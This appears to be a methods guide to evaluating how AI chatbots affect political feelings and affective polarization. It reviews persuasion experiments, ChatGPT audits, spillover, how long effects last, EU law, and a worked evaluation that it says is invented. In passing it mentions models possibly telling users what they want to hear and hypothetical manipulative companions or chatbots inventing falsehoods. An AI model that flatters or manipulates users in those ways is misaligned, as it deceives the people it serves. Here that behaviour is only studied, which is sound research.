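In an experiment by Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote short arguments about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. For some messages, the researchers told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican without naming the party. The researchers randomly assigned 4,955 participants to one of five groups. Three groups read GPT-4 messages written in the role of a member of their own party, in the role of a member of the other party, or with no party role. A fourth group read messages by a human political consultant, and the fifth read nothing. Participants then answered four questions about each issue.

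On average, posing as a member of the reader's own party gave the model no significant advantage over posing as an opponent. The difference was 1.7 points for messages supporting a claim and 0.6 for messages opposing one. Exceptions included a 4.3-point advantage for messages arguing that elections are rigged.

The researchers used identity as an input by varying which party the model imitated, but the only outcome they measured was support for a policy or claim. They could also measure identity and warmth as outcomes by asking participants, after the messages, to respond to the solidarity statements and rate each party on a feeling thermometer.

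The experiment was limited even as a test of identity as an input, because participants correctly identified the party the model was imitating only 46% of the time. An evaluator should add a version in which the model states its party openly, as Kim and colleagues' chatbots did.

A study can also measure affective polarization without treating it as an outcome. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) measured it with three statements that closely match items in Campos and Federico's scale, one from each part. It used the answers to test whether warnings of partisan bias worked differently on more polarized people. The outcome was agreement with a misconception, so the results cannot show whether anyone became more polarized.

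Questions about emotion can be just as misleading. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) describes an experiment in which 122 people spent ten minutes on a simulated platform where 30 AI agents had argued about universal basic income. When the agents held polarized views, participants rated the discussion as more emotional (3.58 out of 5, compared with 2.44) and more driven by group identities (3.00 compared with 2.59). These ratings describe the discussion, and someone can recognise that a discussion is emotional while feeling bored by it.

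*Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?* is one of the few studies to measure feelings toward a group. The 321 college students who took part viewed members of the political out-group more favourably after listening to five AI-generated civic stories. Students randomly assigned versions with more descriptive and emotive language did not change more than the others. An evaluator would also need to test stories written by people to find out whether AI authorship itself matters.

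### What an exposure audit can show

An exposure audit records what a system shows people without testing how it affects them. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, used classifiers to estimate how many posts about the 2024 American election contained AI-generated material. The classifiers flagged about 12% of images and 1.4% of texts as AI-generated. These percentages don't measure how much AI-generated material people saw, because a few posts may have received most of the views.

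The text figure is also sensitive to small errors. Chen and colleagues tested their text classifier on a set in which half the tweets were human, and it scored 0.96 out of 1. On X, where nearly all the tweets may be human, even a rare mistake adds up. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.5% of human tweets, more than a third of the tweets it flagged would be human:

0.5 / 1.37 ≈ 0.36

Chatbot audits have a different problem, which is that the answer depends on who is asking. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, published by a Princeton team in November 2026, audited ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the midterm elections, a browser extension submitted the same political questions through each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two language models,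 which were not told the memory setting, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, while an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6. Memory then accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.6 points. The actual effect was about that size. With memory on, answers also moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

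The audit shows that ChatGPT gave Democrats and Republicans slightly different information, but it does not show whether the difference changed how they felt. Participants rated their feelings toward each party only beforehand, so the audit could test whether people who disliked the other party got more slanted answers, but not whether those answers made them dislike it more. Repeating the feeling thermometer at the end would not have solved this, because every participant read answers generated both with and without memory. Evaluators would have to randomly assign some users to see only answers with memory and others only answers without it, then ask both groups how they feel about the parties. With a slant this small, they would probably need far more than 160 people and repeated exposure.

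An audit can measure feelings more directly by asking users about individual posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten that the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest from accounts they followed, and asked the users about them. The algorithm favoured emotionally charged tweets hostile to an out-group, which users said made them feel worse. This method links reactions to particular tweets, but it relies on users' own judgment of how the tweets affected them. An experiment like Piccardi's is still needed to test whether such reactions add up to colder feelings over a week.

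### When one person's feed changes another's feelings

Most of these experiments compare individuals and assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. That assumption is doubtful on social media. If a friendlier feed puts the voter in a better mood, she may write friendlier posts, which her friends will read even if the experiment did not alter their own feeds.

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain to find evidence that emotions spread between Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of users' posts, and it also changed the posts of their friends in cities where it was not raining. The rain could not affect those friends directly, so the change presumably reached them through Facebook. The study measured emotion in people's writing, so it shares one weakness of the Facebook experiment.

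Researchers call such effects spillover. Suppose that re-ranking a student's feed makes her 3 degrees warmer toward the other party, and that having friends with re-ranked feeds adds at most 2 degrees, depending on how many such friends she has. The table shows what would happen at a university where students mostly follow each other.

| Students with re-ranked feeds | Change in those students | Change in the other students |
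|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Half | +4 | +1 |
| All | +5 | – |

An experiment that re-ranked half the feeds would measure a difference of 4 − 1 = 3 degrees, but re-ranking every feed would warm students by 5. The ordinary comparison misses the other 2 degrees because it doesn't measure what happens when everyone's friends have changed too.

In large national samples, few participants are likely to know each other, so changing some participants' feeds should have almost no effect on the control group. But such studies can't estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that effect to be larger, partly because people who post would have less reason to be hostile. They may be right, though some could instead learn to express hostility in ways the classifier misses.

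Spillover is a more immediate problem when participants interact. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment in which people commented on a shared platform and then rated each other on politeness and shared values. If an AI tool made one person's comments ruder, it could change the ratings given by everyone who read them.

Researchers can fix this by randomly assigning whole groups, such as student residences or group chats. In the example, they would re-rank every feed at some universities and none at others, and would find the full effect of 5 degrees. They could also add universities where they re-rank half the feeds. Students with ordinary feeds at those universities would differ by 1 degree from students at universities with no re-ranking, and that difference is the spillover.

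This design needs more people, because members of a group tend to resemble each other and so provide less independent information. Researchers estimate the cost with a formula:

design effect = 1 + (people per group − 1) × similarity within groups

Here, similarity is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups. With 40 groups of 25 people and a similarity of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so the 1,000 participants provide about as much information as 455 people assigned individually. Splitting the same 1,000 people into 100 groups of 10 raises that number to about 690, so recruiting more groups is usually better than recruiting larger ones. Small groups are useful only if their members talk mainly to each other, since friends in different groups would cause spillover again.

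## Judging whether a change lasts and whether it matters

Suppose an evaluator finds that people who talked with a chatbot rate Republicans 5 points lower than a control group does. Anyone deciding what to do about the chatbot will want to know whether the difference will last until next month, whether 5 points is a lot, whether people act differently as a result, and whether the chatbot did anything wrong.

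### How long the effects of one conversation last

In May 2026, Lira Luttges and colleagues tested with 1,104 Democrats whether a chatbot's effect on warmth toward Republicans lasts. Right after a five-minute chat, those who had talked with a Republican chatbot were 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than those who had talked about pets (d = 0.46). When 924 of the participants rated Republicans again a week later, the difference was 1.03 points (95% interval −0.41 to 2.47; d = 0.05). About a tenth of the effect remained, and the interval makes it unlikely that much more than a quarter did.

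Most of the warmth had clearly faded by the follow-up, though a little may have remained. Many of the later ratings were at or near 0, which makes an average a poor summary, so the researchers also compared people's ranks. By that measure, about 21% of the effect remained, and it was statistically significant. They also combined this follow-up with one from the three-arm experiment and estimated a remaining effect of d = 0.12 (0.02 to 0.23) in 1,467 people. In the more extreme half of partisans, it was 0.26. But they had not planned either analysis in exactly this form, and their planned test of whether extreme partisans responded differently was not significant.

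Kim and colleagues waited at least four weeks and presented their follow-up as an unrelated study, so participants had less reason to remember what the researchers might want. Of the original 1,983 people, 1,627 answered. The four chatbots' effects on warmth no longer differed significantly. The only effect that lasted was among people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them. They still thought their party was further from their own view of the issue, by 3.89 points, compared with 5.36 right after the conversation.

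That is a belief about a group rather than a feeling toward it. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that more than a third of a chatbot's effect on policy views remained after a month. Perhaps what people learn about their party lasts longer than a friendly mood, but these studies differ too much to establish that.

Effects from sources other than AI also fade. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines 77 treatments from 25 published studies that tried to reduce partisan hostility. The average treatment shifted ratings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks.

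### Why fading does not settle the effect of daily use

These results suggest that if the minimum-wage voter talks with a chatbot once, any change in her warmth will be nearly gone in a week or two. They are much weaker evidence about what happens if she talks with it every evening.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose warmth fades at a steady rate, so that 73% of it remains after a day and 11% after a week (0.73⁷ ≈ 0.11). Suppose also that every chat adds the same 9.75 points. After many chats, the warmth left over just before the next one would be:

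left over = effect of one chat × share remaining / (1 − share remaining)

Once a week: 9.75 × 0.11 / 0.89 ≈ 1.2 points

Once a day: 9.75 × 0.73 / 0.27 ≈ 26 points

An effect of 26 points is unlikely in practice. The twentieth chat probably adds much less than the first, because the voter has already heard what the chatbot has to say. But the one-week result doesn't show whether the effect builds up a lot or not at all, which depends on how quickly repeated chats stop working.

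The limited evidence suggests that effects build up only slightly with repeated treatment. *Why Depolarization is Hard* also reports no evidence that effects were substantially larger or longer-lasting when people received several treatments in one sitting or repeated "booster shots" over time. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues and the six-month one by Stray and colleagues found only small effects. However, none of these experiments involved daily conversations about the other party.

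For a regular user, a chatbot's effects during use may matter more than whether they last after she stops. Suppose a companion chatbot leaves the voter colder toward Republicans for a few hours each evening. The coldness might disappear within days if she deleted the app, but she plans to keep using it. To study this, researchers could randomly assign people to chat daily, weekly or once, then collect ratings at random times while people are still using the chatbot and again a month after they stop.

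### How many points are a lot

Lira Luttges and colleagues describe the 4.3-point rise in their before-and-after study as equivalent to reversing eight years of growing partisan animosity. The arithmetic is reasonable. In the surveys that Tyler and Iyengar analysed, the gap between party ratings grew by 27.1 degrees over 40 years, almost entirely because people became colder toward the other party. At that rate, about 0.68 degrees a year, a 4.3-point change would take a little over six years. In the face-to-face interviews alone, the gap grew by 18.9 degrees, so the same change would take about nine years.

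The comparison is still misleading. The 4.3 points come from a study without a control group, and when the team did use one, the effect had mostly disappeared a week later, whereas the national change lasted. A chat also doesn't change whatever made Americans colder in the first place, such as the parties' behaviour, the news and their friends' opinions.

Converting points into years also makes the size of an effect depend on the country. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured four decades of change in twelve countries in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*. Polarization rose most in the United States, rose less in five others and fell in six. In those six there is no rise to reverse, so a 4.3-point effect could not be converted into years.

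Several other comparisons are more useful:

- **The distance between friends and opponents.** According to the *Election 2024 Report*, after that year's American election Democrats rated other Democrats at 75.9 on average, while Republicans rated them at 30.3. A change of 4.3 points covers less than a tenth of that distance.
- **The words on the scale.** Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, quotes the standard instructions for rating political figures. Anything from 0 to 50 means that you "don't care too much for that person". The voter's fall from 40 to 28 would stay within that description.
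- **Other treatments.** Against an average of 5.4 points, 4.3 is ordinary.

None of these gives the smallest change that matters, which evaluators should choose before they collect data. They can ask people in a pilot study whether they now feel colder, warmer or the same toward Republicans. The average change in warmth among those who answer "a little colder" is roughly the smallest change that people notice. Medical researchers use this method for symptoms such as pain, but people may not remember how they felt before. Evaluators can also start from behaviour. If people who differ by 10 points in warmth hardly differ in their willingness to work with a Republican, then a 3-point change is probably too small to affect hiring.

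A threshold also makes a null result more informative. Suppose the evaluator had set the threshold at 3 points. The interval for the effect after a week, −0.41 to 2.47, lies entirely below 3, so the evaluator could conclude that the average effect had become too small to matter, which is a stronger claim than "not statistically significant". With a threshold of 2 points, the same data would be inconclusive.

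Averages can hide harm to a few people. An average fall of 1 point in warmth could mean that everyone's rating fell by 1 point, or that one person in 20 had a 20-point fall and nobody else changed. Evaluators should therefore also report how many people in each group, including the control group, moved by a large amount, say 15 points or more. The control group's figure is needed because some people's ratings will change that much regardless of the treatment.

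### Whether warmer feelings change anything else

Many people worry about partisan hostility because they think it leads citizens to tolerate cheating or violence by their own side. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reports five survey experiments on Americans that tested this. In four, participants played three rounds of a trust game with someone they believed belonged to the other party. The researchers randomly assigned whether this player trusted participants with a large share of the money or sent them nothing, apparently because of their party.

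People who were trusted became much warmer toward the other party and less uncomfortable about mixing with its members. But their support for democratic norms, their estimates of unemployment, and their judgments of their own representatives in Congress did not change. The fifth experiment instead corrected misperceptions about the other party and asked people to think about a friend who belonged to it. Broockman and colleagues argue that real political choices involve many considerations, such as the economy and a candidate's positions, and that general dislike of a party adds little to them.

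Voelkel and colleagues reached a similar result. *Partisan Antipathy and the Erosion of Democratic Norms* (Finkel, Landry and colleagues, 2024) counts eight experiments across the two teams that reduced hostility without reducing anti-democratic attitudes. Finkel and colleagues think this happened because the thermometer measures coldness, which is too mild a feeling to threaten democracy. They compared the thermometer with their own scale of "political sectarianism", which includes items about hating opponents and seeing them as evil. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with anti-democratic attitudes, such as a willingness to reject election results or use violence.

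| Sample | Coldness on the thermometer | Sectarianism scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1,331 Americans | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1,067 other Americans | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 687 of the second group, about seven months later | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The scale did better each time, though only slightly in the last row, where people answered just before the 2022 midterm elections. Finkel and colleagues write that coldness no longer predicted these later attitudes once they accounted for sectarianism. However, their results table gives coldness a coefficient of 0.14 (p = 0.002), so it may still have helped predict them.

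Campos and Federico found a similar pattern in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*. Aversion, which they define as disliking and avoiding opponents, was the most consistent predictor of anti-democratic attitudes. People at the top of the aversion scale supported political violence more than those at the bottom. The difference was 19% of the full range of the violence-support scale among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. People who saw their own party identity as a moral matter sometimes supported democratic norms more strongly.

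These correlations do not refute the experiments, because a third factor could produce them. Someone who distrusts the whole political establishment may both detest the other party and not care about a rigged election, and making them detest the party less would not change their view of elections. Careless answers could also contribute. A participant who picks high numbers for every question would appear sectarian and anti-democratic, but would also appear warm on the thermometer. Finkel and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Campos and Federico say that they cannot establish causation.

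Finkel and colleagues also ran two experiments, each with about 1,600 partisans. Half the participants watched a video in which Democrats and Republicans learn that the other side is less extreme than they thought. Coldness toward the other side fell by 10.8 points in the first experiment and 11.7 in the second. Anti-democratic attitudes fell by only 1.9 and 2.2 points out of 100, and the 1.9-point drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

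In a statistical model, lower sectarianism accounted for the improvement and lower coldness did not. But the video reduced both by almost the same amount (d = 0.47 and 0.48 in the second experiment), so random assignment cannot separate their effects. The model relies on correlations among people's answers, which Finkel and colleagues acknowledge cannot prove a causal sequence. They chose the video because it had reduced anti-democratic attitudes in earlier research, and it may do so directly, by making opponents seem less dangerous.

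The experiments by Broockman and colleagues are therefore the stronger evidence, but only that briefly making Americans warmer toward the other party does little for their commitment to democracy. They don't show that years of hostility are harmless, and Broockman and colleagues leave open whether effects build up over time. Their treatments also mainly reduced hostility, and increasing it might have different consequences.

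Results outside the United States are more worrying. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine countries. Some participants read that political opponents have a lot in common and then listed three similarities. Where this worked, it warmed feelings toward opponents by 3 to 10 points. People also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles, except in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American polarization may be too high for an experiment to reduce. That cannot explain the results of Broockman and colleagues, who did reduce it. Listing similarities may also have changed democratic attitudes directly, since it gives people a reason to respect their opponents' rights whether or not they like them better.

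Aytaç and Teas, in *Affective Polarization and Democratic Erosion*, describe an ongoing American experiment that reduces hostility and then tests whether people punish candidates who violate democratic norms. Choosing a candidate is closer to what voters do than agreeing with a general statement.

For now, an evaluator who finds that a chatbot lowers warmth toward political opponents by 5 points should not report a threat to democracy. A survey meant to detect such a threat should ask directly about election results and political violence. There is stronger evidence that warmth affects people's willingness to mix with opponents.

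### When influence on feelings is wrong

An effect can be large, lasting and consequential without being objectionable. Suppose a chatbot tells the voter that her senator took money from employers to block a higher minimum wage. If this is true, anger is a fitting response, and a chatbot that left it out to keep her calm would serve her badly. A chatbot can also make her feel warmer toward her opponents by telling her something false, such as an exaggerated count of how many of them share her view.

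Evaluators therefore need a standard for judging influence, and there are at least four to choose from.

| Standard | Influence it would condemn | Influence it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: did anyone end up worse off? | A companion makes a user feel so guilty about leaving that he stops sleeping | A failed attempt to frighten someone |
| Reasoning: did the system work around the person's judgement? | A chatbot invents a crime to turn a user against immigrants | True stories about crimes, chosen to make immigrants look dangerous |
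| Consent: did the person agree to this kind of influence? | An assistant has hidden instructions to promote a party | A user asks for a companion that mocks Republicans, and grows to hate them |
| Deliberation: would people reach the same view after hearing all sides? | A chatbot moves people away from the view they would reach after a fair discussion | A chatbot leads people to that view with a bad argument |

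The standards can conflict. The mocking companion meets the consent standard but may fail the harm standard, because its user may treat Republican colleagues worse. Reporting how a system does on each standard is more informative than combining them into one verdict.

### Deliberation as a benchmark

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, turned the idea of deliberation into a test. They used results from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. The test has four steps:

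1. For each of 65 proposals, calculate how far average support changed in earlier polls. The four polls included 2,460 Americans and covered topics such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots.
2. Ask new participants to rate proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. Then randomly assign most of them to discuss that topic with an AI model, and the rest to chat with one about travel.
3. Ask for the ratings again and calculate the average change for each proposal.
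4. Check whether the proposals that gained support in the polls also gained support in the AI conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with 4,088 participants and found that the two sets of changes were positively related, both for American policy (p = 0.02) and for questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such relationship among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to have mattered.

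The average difference between Democrats' and Republicans' views shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged after the AI conversations (+0.03). An AI system can evidently move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation without bringing the two sides closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

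In a separate essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn developers not to train models to match the polls as closely as possible. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern, but do not consider a perfect one ideal. A model might move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, and another random sample of citizens might have reached different conclusions. Opinions also go out of date, and the team left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

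The benchmark covers views on policy, not feelings. To extend it to feelings, organisers of deliberative polls would have to ask participants before and after the discussion how warmly they feel toward each party, so that researchers could compare the changes with those after AI conversations. Deliberation would be a weaker standard for feelings than for policy views, because people who change their minds about taxes after hearing experts have probably found some of the arguments convincing, while people who like their opponents more after a day of discussion may simply have enjoyed the company. Still, if discussion made people warmer toward their opponents and a chatbot made them colder, the chatbot's developers would have good reason to investigate.

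### The European Union's legal test

In Europe, some kinds of manipulation are also illegal. The ban on manipulative systems in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies only if several conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
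- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to that person, to someone else or to a group.

The ban applies only when manipulation affects a decision, so a changed feeling is not enough. The voter's 12-degree loss of warmth would not meet the test, even if the chatbot had lied to her. Emotional harm could still count if it followed from a decision, for example if a companion app deceived a depressed user into giving up treatment and he became seriously ill. The Act's introductory recitals mention psychological health among the interests that manipulation can damage, so such a case seems well within its scope.

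Harm to a group could also qualify, since the article covers harm to people other than the user. A chatbot that used made-up atrocities to persuade people to attack a minority would be a clear example. Hostility that nobody acts on, however widespread, would be much harder to fit the article's wording.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce several large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. Neither the Code nor Article 5 of the EU AI Act defines "significant harm" as a number of points on a psychological scale. Evaluators who need a legal answer should check the current wording and official guidance. They should also record what participants decided and what happened to them afterwards, because a feeling thermometer measures neither.

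## A worked evaluation from plan to report

Suppose a company is about to release a new chat model. An evaluator wants to know whether talking about politics with it for four weeks changes people's feelings toward the other party, their identification with their own party, or their mood. This evaluation and its results are invented, but the formulas and the studies cited for comparison are real.

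### Arms, schedule and questions

The evaluator recruits American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigns them to two groups, or arms. One arm discusses politics with the new model. The other spends the same amount of time discussing subjects such as cooking and films with the same model. This comparison isolates the effect of political talk with this model. To learn whether an older model would have the same effect, the evaluator would need a third arm.

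Giving both arms the same workload should also keep their dropout rates similar. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults. Participants in three arms each had 12 conversations with an AI, and 15.7% of them dropped out. The fourth arm had no conversations, and 10% dropped out. The paper reports no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but the test result (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fits a comparison of the three AI arms alone. If the four arms were equal in size, the gap between 15.7% and 10% is unlikely to be due to chance.

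| When | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Week 0 | Answer the baseline survey and rate their mood at three random times a day |
| Start of week 1 | Learn which subjects they will discuss |
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Have four ten-minute chats a week |
| Week 4 | Rate their mood at random times again, then answer the final survey |
| Week 8 | Answer the survey once more |

Random assignment comes after the baseline week, so people who find the mood prompts too annoying can leave before they are placed in an arm. In the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, 43% of the people who dropped out did so before the day 7 survey.

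Each outcome has one main measure, scored from 0 to 100:

- **Feelings toward the other party:** a feeling thermometer for its ordinary voters.
- **Identification with their own party:** the average of the three solidarity statements, rescaled.
- **Mood:** the average of a week's ratings on a valence slider.

The two secondary measures are participants' thermometer ratings of their own party's voters and their support for their party's usual position on the minimum wage. The evaluator scores the second measure in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans. Otherwise, a rise in Democrats' support for a higher minimum wage and a fall in Republicans' support would cancel out.

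### Writing the plan down first

Before collecting data, the evaluator preregisters the study by publishing a dated plan. This is supposed to prevent p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced p-hacking, and many registrations were too vague to restrict what researchers did later. Trials with a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking, but researchers who write such plans may be more careful anyway.

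The evaluator's plan therefore includes the main measures, the sample size, the regression equation, the subgroups, the smallest effect that would matter, and the rules for excluding people. Lira Luttges and colleagues preregistered their exclusion rules, and in the experiment on choosing a real conversation they excluded anyone who sent the chatbot no messages. That rule applies after random assignment, so it could make the groups less comparable, because a political chatbot might put off different people than a chatbot that talks about pets. The evaluator excludes people only for things that happened before assignment, such as failing a bot check in the baseline survey.

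When a study departs from its plan, the report should say how. Lira Luttges and colleagues disclosed that a mistake in their recruitment settings gave them 608 participants in one experiment instead of the planned 500. Kim and colleagues listed several changes, including that they had registered people's willingness to have similar political discussions in future as a primary outcome but reported it as a secondary one. People who talked with the agreeing chatbot from their own party were more willing to do so than people in each of the other three conditions. Anyone considering such conversations as a way to reduce polarization should give that result more weight than the label "secondary" suggests.

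### How many people

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) recommends thinking about how many people could change at all. Suppose 40% of participants already rate the other party's voters so low that they can't go much lower. Among the other 60%, half don't change, 40% become 10 points colder and 10% become 10 points warmer. The average change is:

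0.6 × [0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10] = −1.8

An average drop of about two points could therefore mean that nearly a quarter of users became 10 points colder. The evaluator decides this would matter and sets two points as the threshold for every outcome.

The number of people needed in each arm is about:

people per arm = 2 × 7.85 × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between baseline and final scores. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% significance level. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version of this formula.

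| Smallest effect | No baseline | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 392 | 294 | 200 |
| d = 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 |

A two-point shift on a scale with a standard deviation of 20 is a d of 0.1, so detecting it requires the larger sample sizes. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. Adjusting for a baseline measure that correlates with the outcome at r = 0.7 cuts the required sample roughly in half.

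It is risky to assume a high correlation. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations from 20 health trials, and the average was 0.50. An evaluator who assumed 0.7 and found 0.5 would have recruited 800 people per arm when the study needed 1,180.

Feelings about parties seem to be more stable than that. When Kim and colleagues surveyed people again at least four weeks later, baseline answers and background characteristics together accounted for 72% of the variation in warmth toward the other party, equivalent to an r of about 0.85. The standard deviation was 23.8. The evaluator uses slightly more cautious figures for warmth and the health-trial average for mood. The other figures are guesses that a pilot study should check.

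| Outcome | Standard deviation | r | People per arm to detect two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party | 24 | 0.8 | 810 |
| Identification with own party | 20 | 0.7 | 800 |
| Mood (weekly average) | 16 | 0.5 | 750 |

Testing three main outcomes also requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the largest required sample to about 1,090 people per arm. The evaluator therefore wants 1,100 people per arm to answer the final survey. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial with 486 American undergraduates, 74% of one arm and 72% of the other answered at week 4. The evaluator expects to lose a quarter of participants and so recruits 1,100 / 0.75 ≈ 1,470 people per arm.

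### What a baseline costs

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found that asking the same question twice did not bias results. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* tested this again with 13,163 American adults and six classic experiments. Effects were consistently but only slightly smaller when people had answered the question beforehand. This matters most when an evaluator hopes to show that a model has no effect, because asking the question at baseline moves the measured effect closer to zero. Leaving a week between the baseline survey and the first chat should help, since people will remember their answers less well.

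A longer study may also lose more participants. But *balancing precision and retention in experimental design* reports that the precision gained from a baseline can outweigh a significant loss of participants. With r = 0.7, the formula implies that a study with a baseline could lose nearly half its participants and still be as precise as a full sample without one. Losing participants can also bias the result, though, even if the study stays as precise.

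### Analysing the scores

The evaluator fits the same equation to each outcome:

final score = a + b × arm + c × baseline score

The arm is 1 for politics and 0 for other topics, so b is the estimated effect of talking about politics. Suppose the politics arm's average warmth toward the other party went from 26.8 to 24.9, while the other arm's went from 26.3 to 26.4. If c is 0.8, then:

b = (24.9 − 26.4) − 0.8 × (26.8 − 26.3) = −1.9

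Comparing only the final scores would give −1.5 but ignore the politics arm's slightly warmer start. Comparing the changes would give −2.0 but overcorrect for that difference because of regression to the mean. Walters and colleagues' formulas also show that adjusting for the baseline never requires more people than comparing changes.

The evaluator analyses warmth toward each party separately. Relative to the other arm, warmth toward people's own party rose by 0.6 points and warmth toward the other party fell by 1.9 points, so the gap between the two ratings grew by 2.5 points. About three quarters of that growth came from colder feelings toward the other party.

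With three independent outcomes, each tested at the 0.05 level, and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The Holm method keeps this chance to at most 5%. The evaluator sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 3, the second with 0.05 / 2 and the third with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

| Outcome | p-value | Threshold | Passes? |
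|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party | 0.0015 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Identification with own party | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| Mood | 0.40 | Not tested | No |

Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on how researchers group their outcomes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028) but did not detectably change emotional state. The researchers had preregistered these as two separate predictions, so they did not correct for testing both. The Holm method would have required a p-value below 0.025 for loneliness, which the result narrowly missed. Their choice is defensible because they made it in advance, but the result is less certain than the headline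 suggests.

**Subgroups.** The plan includes one subgroup comparison, a direct test of whether the effect differs between strong partisans and everyone else. In Kim and colleagues' study, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with participants raised warmth toward that party by 5.7 points among Democrats and 2.7 among Republicans. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 0 to 5.9 points for the difference, so Democrats and Republicans may have responded very differently or almost identically.

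The invented study would also have trouble detecting a difference in effect between strong partisans and other participants. If half the participants are strong partisans, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, twice that of the main effect. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.4 points or more.

### People who drop out

In the invented study, 1,102 people in the politics arm (75.0%) and 1,110 in the other arm (75.5%) answer the final survey. Although these rates are almost identical, the remaining participants may not be comparable, because the politics arm may have lost people whom the chats made angry while the other arm lost people who were bored.

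*Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2022) shows that the most common test for bias from dropout does not, in general, test whether the comparison between arms is still valid. It proposes tests that use baseline data instead. In this evaluation, the evaluator compares baseline warmth across arms, separately for people who stayed and people who left. Kim and colleagues' follow-up check was less informative because it combined all four conditions. They checked whether the remaining sample had the same mix of parties, races, education levels and sexes as the original one, which could not show whether different kinds of people had left different conditions.

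Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2024) emphasise in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* that the timing of dropout also matters. People who leave before random assignment make the sample less representative, but only those who leave afterwards can make the arms different from each other. Their free software, *attritevis*, plots when people left each arm.

Even in a carefully designed study, more people can drop out of one group than another. Zhao and colleagues gave their control group a one-day break from AI partly to prevent this, but two weeks after the study, 76% of the 14-day group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. The lower loneliness they found in that survey is therefore weaker evidence than the result during the study.

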